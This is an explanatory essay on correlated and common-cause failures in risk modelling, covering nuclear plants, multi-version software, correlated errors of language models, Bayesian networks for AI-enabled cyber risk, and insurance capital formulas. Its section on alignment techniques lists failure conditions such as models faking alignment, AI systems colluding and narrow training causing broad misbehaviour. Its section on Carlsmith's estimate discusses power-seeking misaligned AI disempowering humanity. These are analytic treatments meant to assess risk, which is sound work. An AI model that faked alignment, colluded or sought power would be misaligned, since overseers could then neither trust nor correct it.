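The parameters come from plant records. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' event reports and two collections of equipment failure reports for failures that contributed to a common-cause event, then code them into a database. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance describes this process. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) gives an early set of estimates. The latest general update appears to be *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022). It uses only the most recent 15 years of data, through 2020,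 which the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes as a compromise between reflecting current performance and having enough data.

Joint failures are so rare that a type of component may have none on record, but its beta may still be above zero. Analysts therefore start from a prior distribution based on wider experience and update it with the component's own record. For example, if the prior carries as much weight as 100 failures, 2 of them joint, and a valve has 20 failures on record, none of them joint, the updated beta is 2/120, or 1.7 percent. The result depends heavily on which wider experience counts as relevant, so Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) built separate priors for particular types of component in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*.

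An average over many plants also hides differences in the causes of failure. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a method that includes those causes in the estimate. Suppose 10 percent of failures from design flaws are joint, compared with 1 percent of failures from wear. In a plant where 80 percent of failures come from wear and 20 percent from design flaws, 2.8 percent of all failures are joint. If those shares were reversed, 8.2 percent would be joint.

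The standard estimates can also be too high. NRC staff have pointed to two difficult choices that may lead analysts to overestimate shared failures: which components belong in one group, and how to treat failures that cross from one reactor unit to another.

### Order, feedback and degrees of failure

Even with good data on shared causes, a standard fault tree leaves out some features of how systems fail, such as the order of failures. Suppose a hospital has a backup generator and a switch that connects it when the mains supply fails. If the switch breaks before the mains fail, the hospital loses power. If the switch breaks an hour after the mains fail, the generator is already running and the hospital keeps its power. An AND gate over the two failures treats both sequences as the same.

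A fault tree also can't contain a loop, because no event in the tree can be among its own causes. When a battery overheats, the heat can speed up the reactions that produce more heat, so an analyst who draws this as a tree has to cut the loop somewhere.

Basic events also either happen or don't, so a tree can't easily represent partial failure. Suppose a plant needs 100 litres of water a second and each of its two pumps can deliver 100. If wear reduces both to 60, together they still deliver enough. Counting worn pumps as failed would wrongly show a total loss of supply, but counting them as working would leave out the shortfall if one then stopped.

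Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, write that analysts often cover such gaps with cautious assumptions, which leaves nobody sure how cautious the result is. They extend a method called Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory, or D²T², which keeps the tree but models the dependent parts separately:

1. The analyst picks out the components that depend on one another.
2. A small side model, such as a Markov model (which describes how a system moves between states at given rates), produces their joint probabilities. Records can supply these instead if there are enough of them.
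3. Software turns the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on whether each component has failed. No two paths through the chart can happen together, so their probabilities add exactly.
4. Along each path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent components and uses the joint probability for the dependent ones.

For example, suppose two pumps share a load, and when one stops the other has to work harder. The side model gives a probability of 0.002 that both fail and 0.008 that each fails alone, so each pump's marginal probability of failure is 0.01. The system fails if a valve sticks, which has probability 0.001, or if the valve works and both pumps fail. The total probability of failure is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002 = 0.0030. Multiplying the pumps' marginal probabilities to get the chance that both fail would give a total of only 0.0011.

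The earlier version of the method handled dependence between basic events. The 2025 version also handles dependence between groups of components and between whole trees. If a backup system starts only when the main one fails, the analyst models the two systems together and then replaces each with a single event in the tree. If two trees share a component, the analyst calculates each tree's probability with that component working and with it broken, multiplies the two trees' probabilities in each case, and adds the products, weighted by the probability of each case. For the two pumps on one power supply, this gives 0.001 × 1 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0011, which matches the result from the cut sets.

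Tolo and Andrews's final formula omits those likelihoods. In their own example it would give a joint probability above 1, so anyone using the method has to put the likelihoods back. They illustrate the method only with symbols, so it is unclear how much it would change the result for a real plant.

### The pressure tank under three assumptions

Often the analyst has no side model and does not know how strong the dependence is. In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) calculated a fault tree for a pressurized tank, taken from a 1981 NRC handbook, under different assumptions about the dependence at each gate. The top event happens if the tank fails, if one particular relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with any one of three other parts (an on-switch, a timer and a second relay). Each component's failure probability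 is a range, such as 50 to 150 per million for the pressure switch.

| Assumption | Probability of the top event, per million |
|---|---|
| All gates independent | 29.5 to 40.5 |
| A mixture of assumptions | 29.5 to 65.5 |
| Dependence unknown at every gate | 25.0 to 190.5 |

In the mixed case, each gate has its own dependence assumption, from independence to perfect correlation, except one, where the dependence is left unspecified. Most of the increase comes from the gate where the pressure switch and another part must both fail. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues set the correlation there to only 0.15, but at the top of the ranges this raises the chance of that joint failure from 0.03 to 25 per million, a factor of about 750. Under independence, this joint failure adds very little to the total, which comes almost entirely from the tank and the relay.

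The case with unknown dependence uses the Fréchet bounds at every gate. If the tank's risk has to stay below 100 per million, the tank passes under independence and under the mixed assumptions, but it may or may not pass if the dependence is unknown.

### Programs that teams wrote separately

Engineers can consult decades of failure records for nuclear equipment, but much of the evidence on joint failure in software and AI safeguards comes from experiments. The best known is Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of 27 missile-launch programs, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson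 then ran a million more tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 that their separate failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

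In the published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million tests, or 0.07 percent. When one program failed on a test, a second program chosen at random failed on the same test 1.8 percent of the time, which resembles a beta factor of nearly 0.02. Voting still helped a great deal. If a vote of three counts as failed whenever two of the programs fail, the average trio failed on 37 tests. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed on about 1.

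The mistakes came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching was not an obvious explanation. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the faults to the specification either. They warned that the result came from a single problem and might not extend to others.

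Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents and traced many of the joint failures to its hard or ambiguous parts. Using different programming languages did little to prevent these failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies their model to any two roles, such as a model that writes code and one that checks it. Let f(x) be the chance that the first fails on input x, and g(x) the chance that the second does. Even if they work separately on every input,

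P(both fail) = average of f(x) × g(x) = average f × average g + Cov(f, g)

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both programs. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, each program fails on half of the hard inputs, and neither fails on an easy one. Each program then fails 0.5 percent of the time. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25 percent of all inputs, which is 100 times the 0.0025 percent expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller later showed that the covariance can also be negative if the programs use methods with different weak points, so that they fail together less often than independent programs would.

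This mechanism is hard to avoid with language models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then counted how often each pair of remaining programs failed the same tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. On extreme inputs, such as the largest a program has to handle, the figure was 72 percent.

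Majority voting raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of the gain that independence would have allowed, compared with 24 percent for five from one model. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 the best model reached alone.

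Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying error, which showed up differently depending on other details of the code. Counting shared failures can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are. The study left out the largest models of its time and problems that were very easy or very hard for the models it tested, so its percentages may not apply to stronger systems.

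### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two models can fail on the same question and still give different answers, which a voter or a checker could notice. It is worse if they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens:

| Test | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Random choice among wrong answers |
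|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract independent guessers too. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of shared training data. The reason matters less to someone who relies on a vote, because the wrong answer wins either way.

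Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Buying from several vendors may therefore give less protection as models improve.

Kim and colleagues found that when a model graded other models against its own answers, it overstated the accuracy of those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. They also simulated firms that each use a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

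A more recent test shows that a large vote may add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair to voting, since weaker models pulled the vote down. A user who doesn't know in advance which model is best would want to compare the vote with a typical model.

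### Do AI alignment techniques share failure modes?

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Their seven techniques are:

- Human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
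- Representation engineering, which finds concepts such as honesty inside a model and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the combined result.

Dung and Mai set these against seven conditions that might defeat a technique. "Yes" means that they expect the condition to threaten it:

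| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
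| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour does not carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In a fault tree, an AND gate joins the failures of the techniques that a developer combines, and each condition is a basic event that those failures can share. Five conditions each threaten human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so combining those three adds little protection against any of the five. Only the last condition threatens both debate and representation engineering. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on that combination, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

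The table presents an argument rather than measured results. Some entries draw on experiments showing, for example, that models trained with human feedback can misbehave broadly after narrow training on insecure code. Others rest on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. The table also disagrees with the text in places. According to the text, for example, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI.

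The choice of conditions also makes overlap more likely. Dung and Mai looked for general failure modes, which can affect many techniques, and left out weaknesses specific to one, because the general ones are more dangerous to a layered defence. The number of shared entries is therefore weak evidence of what fraction of all failures the techniques share. A "yes" also means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. To calculate how likely a whole stack is to fail, an analyst would need the probability of each condition and the chance that each technique fails under it, neither of which Dung and Mai estimate.

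## Bayesian networks and correlated estimates

A Bayesian network can include the probabilities missing from Dung and Mai's table. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on its parents, the variables that point to it. A shared cause in a standard fault tree disables every part it affects, but in a network it can also just make several failures more likely.

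### One hidden driver

Suppose an attacker has to complete five steps to steal a company's data, such as breaking in, finding a password and copying the files out. One attacker in five is skilled. A skilled attacker completes each step with probability 0.9 and an unskilled one with probability 0.2, and for any given attacker the steps are independent. In the network, an arrow runs from the attacker's skill to each step.

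Taken alone, every step has the same marginal probability of success:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

Multiplying five of these gives 0.34⁵ = 0.0045, or about 1 attack in 220. To get the true figure, the analyst has to calculate the chance for each kind of attacker first and average afterwards:

P(all five steps) = 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.118

That is about 1 attack in 8, or 26 times the first answer.

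The analyst can also reason from results back to causes. If an attacker completes the first step, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 20 percent to 53 percent (0.18 / 0.34). After three successful steps it is 96 percent, while a failure at the first step lowers it from 20 percent to 3 percent. Software for Bayesian networks updates every variable in this way whenever the analyst enters an observation.

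### Filling in the tables

Each variable comes with a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. All five steps in the example have the same one:

| Attacker | Step succeeds | Step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unskilled | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The network needs 11 numbers, one for the share of skilled attackers and two for each step. Without the network, the joint distribution of six yes-or-no variables takes 63. The network needs fewer because it has no arrows between the steps, which means that the steps are related only through skill. If a clumsy break-in also alerts the guards and makes the next step harder, the network needs an arrow between those two steps.

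A variable's probability table grows quickly as parents are added. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. Few people could supply that many sensible estimates, so analysts often use a shortcut called the noisy-OR gate. They estimate only the probability that each cause would produce the effect by itself, then combine the probabilities for the causes that are present, using the formula for at least one thing going wrong. With ten parents, they need ten estimates instead of 1,024. The gate requires each cause to act separately, so it can't represent causes that strengthen each other.

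*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate of this kind for attackers who can try several ways into a system. If a fraudulent email works with probability 0.3 and a software flaw with probability 0.2, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The paper uses a different gate when choosing one route rules out the others. An attacker who is equally likely to choose either route gets in with probability 0.25.

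Analysts normally add a "leak" to the noisy-OR gate, a small probability that the effect happens through a route missing from the model. Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. Their printed formula for cases where an attacker must meet every requirement, rather than any one, wrongly gives a missing requirement a value of 1 instead of 0. An attacker who met none of the requirements would therefore be certain to succeed. For whole attack paths they multiply the probabilities of the steps, which avoids the problem.

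The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. If a firm guards its servers exactly when attackers are active, and attackers are active exactly when the servers are unguarded, no state of the world fits both probability tables. An analyst can avoid the loop by splitting the variables by time, so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences, which affect next year's attacks. Murray and colleagues use one network for a single year, which leaves out such reactions.

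### Multiplying steps without independence

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps is exactly right, with or without independence, if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

For the five-step attack, the conditional probabilities climb because each success makes it more likely that the attacker is skilled:

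| Step | Chance of success, given success at all earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.871 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.118 |

The analyst does not have to mention attackers' skill as long as the estimates already reflect it. This is difficult in practice because someone estimating the fifth step has to picture only the attackers who have completed the first four, and it is easy to picture attackers in general instead.

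Conditioning each step only on the previous one is also not enough. In this example, each step after the first would get a probability of 0.571, and the product would be 0.036, less than a third of the true figure. In the cyber models that accompany Murray and colleagues' method, experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded. The product of these estimates is correct if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that every step so far has succeeded, and too low if they consider only the previous step.

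### The argument over Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over his method applies to any estimate made this way.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
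|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand strategy | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
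| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent a year later.

Critics suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and gets a product that is far too small. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter guessed that this was the main methodological reason for disagreeing with the report's 5 percent estimate. The chain rule is sound, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the list of steps.

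The estimates can all be slightly too low for the same reason. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, or may hesitate to write down a probability near 1. If each of Carlsmith's first five estimates were a fifth higher, the combined probability would rise from 5.1 to 12.8 percent. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but a habit of caution lowers every estimate.

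The list can also leave out routes to the same outcome. If a catastrophe could happen even though one of the six statements is false, the product covers only part of the risk. A network would need a leak term, which is the probability that the outcome happens through an unlisted route, to cover the rest.

The choice of which outcome to break into steps also affects the estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's report treats the task as avoiding catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. That framing might bias both Carlsmith and the reviewers towards low estimates. Nate Soares similarly thought it more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any of several failures would be enough. Long chains of conditional probabilities make the final outcome look unlikely, whether it is disaster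 or safety. If safety required five things to go right, each with probability 0.8 given the others before it, the chance of safety would be only 33 percent.

Carlsmith accepted that the worry was fair but replied that refusing to split a claim up can hide how many things have to be true at once. An appendix to the report therefore restates the argument with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. Carlsmith conceded that this does not deal with catastrophes in which some premise is false.

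The method can't explain the whole disagreement. Soares made quick estimates for three broader premises that implied a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, and considered even that a bit low, partly because of the same fallacy. But Soares thought a gap as large as 5 to 77 percent reflected real disagreement about AI. Rewriting the steps in another form is an easy way to check an estimate like Carlsmith's. If the answer changes a lot, the estimator's views about the separate steps are inconsistent.

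### When two estimates share one error

An attacker's skill is a fact about the attacker, but a hidden driver can also be a gap in the analyst's knowledge. Suppose two identical pumps fail independently, and the analyst doesn't know whether pumps of this type fail 1 percent or 3 percent of the time. Both rates seem equally likely, so the average is 2 percent. Squaring it gives a chance of 0.0004 that both pumps fail. But the pumps are the same type, so either both have the low rate or both have the high one:

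(0.01² + 0.03²) / 2 = 0.0005

The mean of the squares exceeds the square of the mean by the variance of the uncertain rate. Here the difference is 25 percent, but it is much larger when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, as it often does for rare failures.

Apostolakis and Kaplan warned engineers about this in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Nuclear analysts usually describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. They state its width as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

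mean of the square / square of the mean = e^(σ²), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

With an error factor of 10 (σ = 1.40) and a median failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the mean rate is 0.0027. The chance that both pumps fail is then 0.00005, which is 7.1 times the 0.000007 obtained by squaring the mean. With an error factor of 3, the ratio is 1.6.

Analysts usually carry such uncertainty through a model by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain number, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws a separate rate for each pump, some runs combine a low rate for one with a high rate for the other, which can't happen when both rates are the same unknown number. The average result then converges to the square of the mean rate, so the simulation understates the risk however many runs it makes. Drawing one rate per run and using it for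 both pumps corrects this. A Bayesian network represents the shared rate as a parent of both failures.

The arithmetic is the same as for the skilled attacker, but the two cases call for different responses. Over many attacks, the company will meet both kinds of attacker. The pumps have only one true rate, and testing more pumps of the same type would give a more precise estimate of it.

### Sampling each step separately

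The same mistake can occur when estimates come from people. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), Froolow ran a Monte Carlo simulation of Carlsmith's six steps, using the spread of survey answers for each step instead of a single probability. Many of the simulated products were tiny, because one very low answer shrinks the whole product. Froolow put the best estimate of the risk at about 1.6 percent and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

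Critics objected that the simulation drew the steps separately, as if a person's answer to one question said nothing about their answers to the others. People who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the rest. Take an extreme case with two respondents, one who answers 90 percent to all six questions and one who answers 30 percent. Either the computer keeps each person's answers together, or it mixes them:

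| | Answers kept together | Each step drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 26.6% | 4.7% |
| Chance that the risk is below 3% | 50% | 66% |
| Chance that the risk is above 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of the risk | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Mixing the two respondents' answers produces mostly middling opinions that neither holds, and cuts the average risk by a factor of nearly six. The geometric mean doesn't change, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and dependence doesn't affect the average of a sum, so anyone who summarises the results with a geometric mean will miss the problem. But a policymaker who wants the overall probability of a catastrophe, giving both respondents equal weight, needs the ordinary average.

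Real survey answers are less tightly linked than in this example, so the effect would be smaller. If respondents who rate one step as likely tend to rate the next as unlikely, separate draws overstate the average instead. An analyst who has the individual answers can account for these correlations by multiplying each person's six numbers before averaging.

### How recent AI risk models handle it

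Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, partly address both problems. They calculate the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Each expert first estimates these factors alone, then revises the estimates after a group discussion. For each factor, experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The analysts fit a distribution to these answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

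In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that person, which avoids mixing optimists with pessimists. This does not capture uncertainty that affects all of one expert's answers. Suppose an expert thinks that each of five steps succeeds with probability 0.4 if AI is of little use to attackers and 0.8 if it is very useful, and considers the two cases equally likely. Drawing the five probabilities separately gives an average chance of 0.078 that all the steps succeed, while drawing them together gives 0.169. Sampling one expert at a time also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

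In this method, a shared cause in the world, such as an attacker's skill, should be a common parent in the network. How far the cyber models do this is unclear. After describing common parents and a more technical alternative, Murray and colleagues write that for their cyber example "we decided against using these more advanced methods", which could mean either or both. The models do account for much of the effect of skill in another way, because each covers a single type of attacker, though skill still varies within a type. In the five-step example, separate models for skilled and unskilled attackers would give 0.59 and 0.0003, and averaging these, weighted by the number of attackers of each type, gives the correct 0.118.

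The cyber models include AI capability as a shared cause. Experts estimate what attackers could do with an AI system that can solve a given task on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Two benchmarks therefore act as parents of the other factors. Each factor depends on only one of them, which keeps the tables small. A model with ten factors and five capability levels requires 50 estimates from each expert, and making every factor depend on both benchmarks would raise that to 250.

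Murray and colleagues note that they leave out the dependence between the chance of success and the number of attackers. More people are likely to try an attack that usually works. Suppose there will be either 100 attackers who succeed 10 percent of the time or 300 who succeed 30 percent of the time, with equal probability. Multiplying the averages, 200 attackers and 20 percent, gives 40 successes, but the true average is 50. They also warn that their method probably understates the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of the harm, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

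### What the cyber models found

A companion report applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states conducting espionage. It compares the expected yearly loss under three conditions: no AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in nearly all the scenarios, most of all for amateur email fraud, and the more capable system generally raised it further. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The October 2025 AI lowered the expected loss in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attributed this partly to the use of language models to make the estimates. The models predicted that AI tools would get in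 the attackers' way, and they gave narrower ranges than the original figures had.

The researchers used language models because human estimates were expensive. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and a language model playing five cybersecurity experts made them for the other eight. Where both groups made estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Errors in the same direction compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is about 37 times too low. In the shared scenario, the humans' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

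The five simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. That may reflect real agreement, but one model wrote all five sets of answers, so the answers may share its mistakes. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the numbers directly for decisions.

### From a network to a safety threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks for a different purpose, to tell when an AI system has become too dangerous to release without further safeguards. They reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI companies have published and found that they generally contain no probabilities. Most draw a yes-or-no line at some ability, using words like "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. A few contain numbers, such as the threshold from Magic, an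 AI coding company, which is a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, but Magic doesn't give a probability that such attacks will follow.

Jackson and colleagues, for example, break a threshold about AI-assisted phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) into variables such as how convincing the messages are, how well they target the victim, how much of the work is automated and how many are sent. They then look for evidence on each. In one experiment, people clicked on 54 percent of AI-written messages, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, and on 12 percent of ordinary phishing messages. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier.

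Multiplying those two increases would not give the effect of AI. The count starts in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so other causes explain some of the growth. The variables also share a parent, since access to a capable model makes messages both more convincing and cheaper to send. A network can represent this only if someone estimates how much of each change is due to AI.

Jackson and colleagues present Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks, but one that typically needs historical data. The two can be combined, as Murray and colleagues do when they run a simulation on a Bayesian network filled in by experts. Jackson and colleagues raise more serious objections to their own proposal: data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and the network's structure needs regular review as attackers change their methods. They suggest testing a network by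 giving it the data from before a known incident and checking whether it predicts what followed. They do not propose a definitive threshold, and they think society should decide what level of risk is intolerable.

### Estimating in bands

When data are this scarce, precise probabilities can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore ask assessors to place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity. They borrow the approach from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the sequences of events that lead to an accident. A simple scenario has three links:

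P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier ones, so the product doesn't assume independence. But multiplying the probabilities widens the band. If each of three links has a band that spans a factor of ten, the product's band spans a factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent, the product will usually be near the middle of that band. If an assessor always leans towards the low end, it will be near the bottom, which is the multiple-stage problem again.

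Assessors look for interactions in a separate step. They go through pairs of the system's features, such as a skill and a kind of knowledge, and ask whether the two together open a route to harm that neither would alone. For groups of three or more features, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from lists of known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check them all. One of their examples combines logical reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system.

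When several scenarios affect the same group of features, the method reports the highest risk level so that minor scenarios don't dilute a severe one. However, this maximum doesn't rise as moderate risks accumulate. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a single figure for a whole AI system hides how its risks differ and interact. Their report card includes one overall maximum, but it also gives separate results for each group of features and each broad kind of harm to society.

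Bayesian networks are one suggested option for clusters of related scenarios. Without a network, two scenarios that depend on the same capability appear as separate entries in the results. A reader can see how likely and how severe each is, but not that a single advance in AI could make both happen.

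## Correlation matrices and copulas

Building a Bayesian network requires naming the shared causes and estimating their effects. Banks and insurers often skip that step. For each risk, they calculate how much money they would need to survive a bad year. They then choose a correlation for every pair of risks and combine the amounts with one formula.

### The square-root formula

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the separate capital figures and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between risks i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same risk. The combined figure is

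S = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × Sᵢ × Sⱼ)

With two risks this is √(S₁² + S₂² + 2ρS₁S₂). With three risks of 100 and the same correlation between every pair, it gives:

| Correlation | Sum under the root | Combined capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 173 |
| 0.25 | 45,000 | 212 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 300 |

As with the 100 bank loans, even a modest correlation greatly increases the aggregate when there are many risks. A hundred risks of 100 each combine to 1,000 at correlation 0 and 5,074 at correlation 0.25.

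The formula comes from the rule for the variance of a sum. Suppose capital is the distance from the average loss to the 99.5 percent value at risk. For a normal (bell-curve) loss, that distance is 2.576 standard deviations. If the losses are jointly normal, their total is normal too, so the combined capital is 2.576 standard deviations of the total, and the variance rule turns into the formula above. The same argument works for every elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed t distribution. Real losses need not belong to this family, and stock returns do not, according to *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* (2011).

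For other distributions, the formula's result can be too low or too high. Suppose an insurer has two independent contracts. A reinsurer caps the loss on each, and each contract's annual result is equally likely to be anything from a loss of €1 million to a gain of €1 million. The 99.5 percent figure for each contract is €0.99 million. With a correlation of 0, the formula gives €1.40 million for the two together, but the true figure is €1.80 million. The insurer would have to enter a correlation of 0.65 to get the right answer, even though the contracts are independent. For two independent losses that follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail, the formula's result is 12 percent too high.

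The correlation in the matrix is therefore partly chosen to make the formula give the right result. European insurance supervisors also face this problem, and EIOPA's *The underlying assumptions in the standard formula for the Solvency Capital Requirement* (2014) has a separate section on choosing the correlation for independent risks.

The formula also assumes that losses add. *Risk Aggregation and Risk Magnification* (Sun, 2017) gives a case where they don't. An annuity pays a customer $1 a year for life, and the insurer loses money if interest rates fall or the customer lives longer than expected. The insurer needs $14.88 today to cover the expected payments.

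| Stress | Loss |
|---|---|
| Interest rates fall | $6.44 |
| Customer lives longer | $1.22 |
| Square-root formula, correlation 0 | $6.55 |
| Sum of the two | $7.66 |
| Both stresses at once | $8.98 |

Longer lives mean more payments in the distant future, and low interest rates raise the cost of funding those payments the most. The harms therefore interact, and the combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses. No correlation up to 1 can represent this, because the formula never gives more than that sum.

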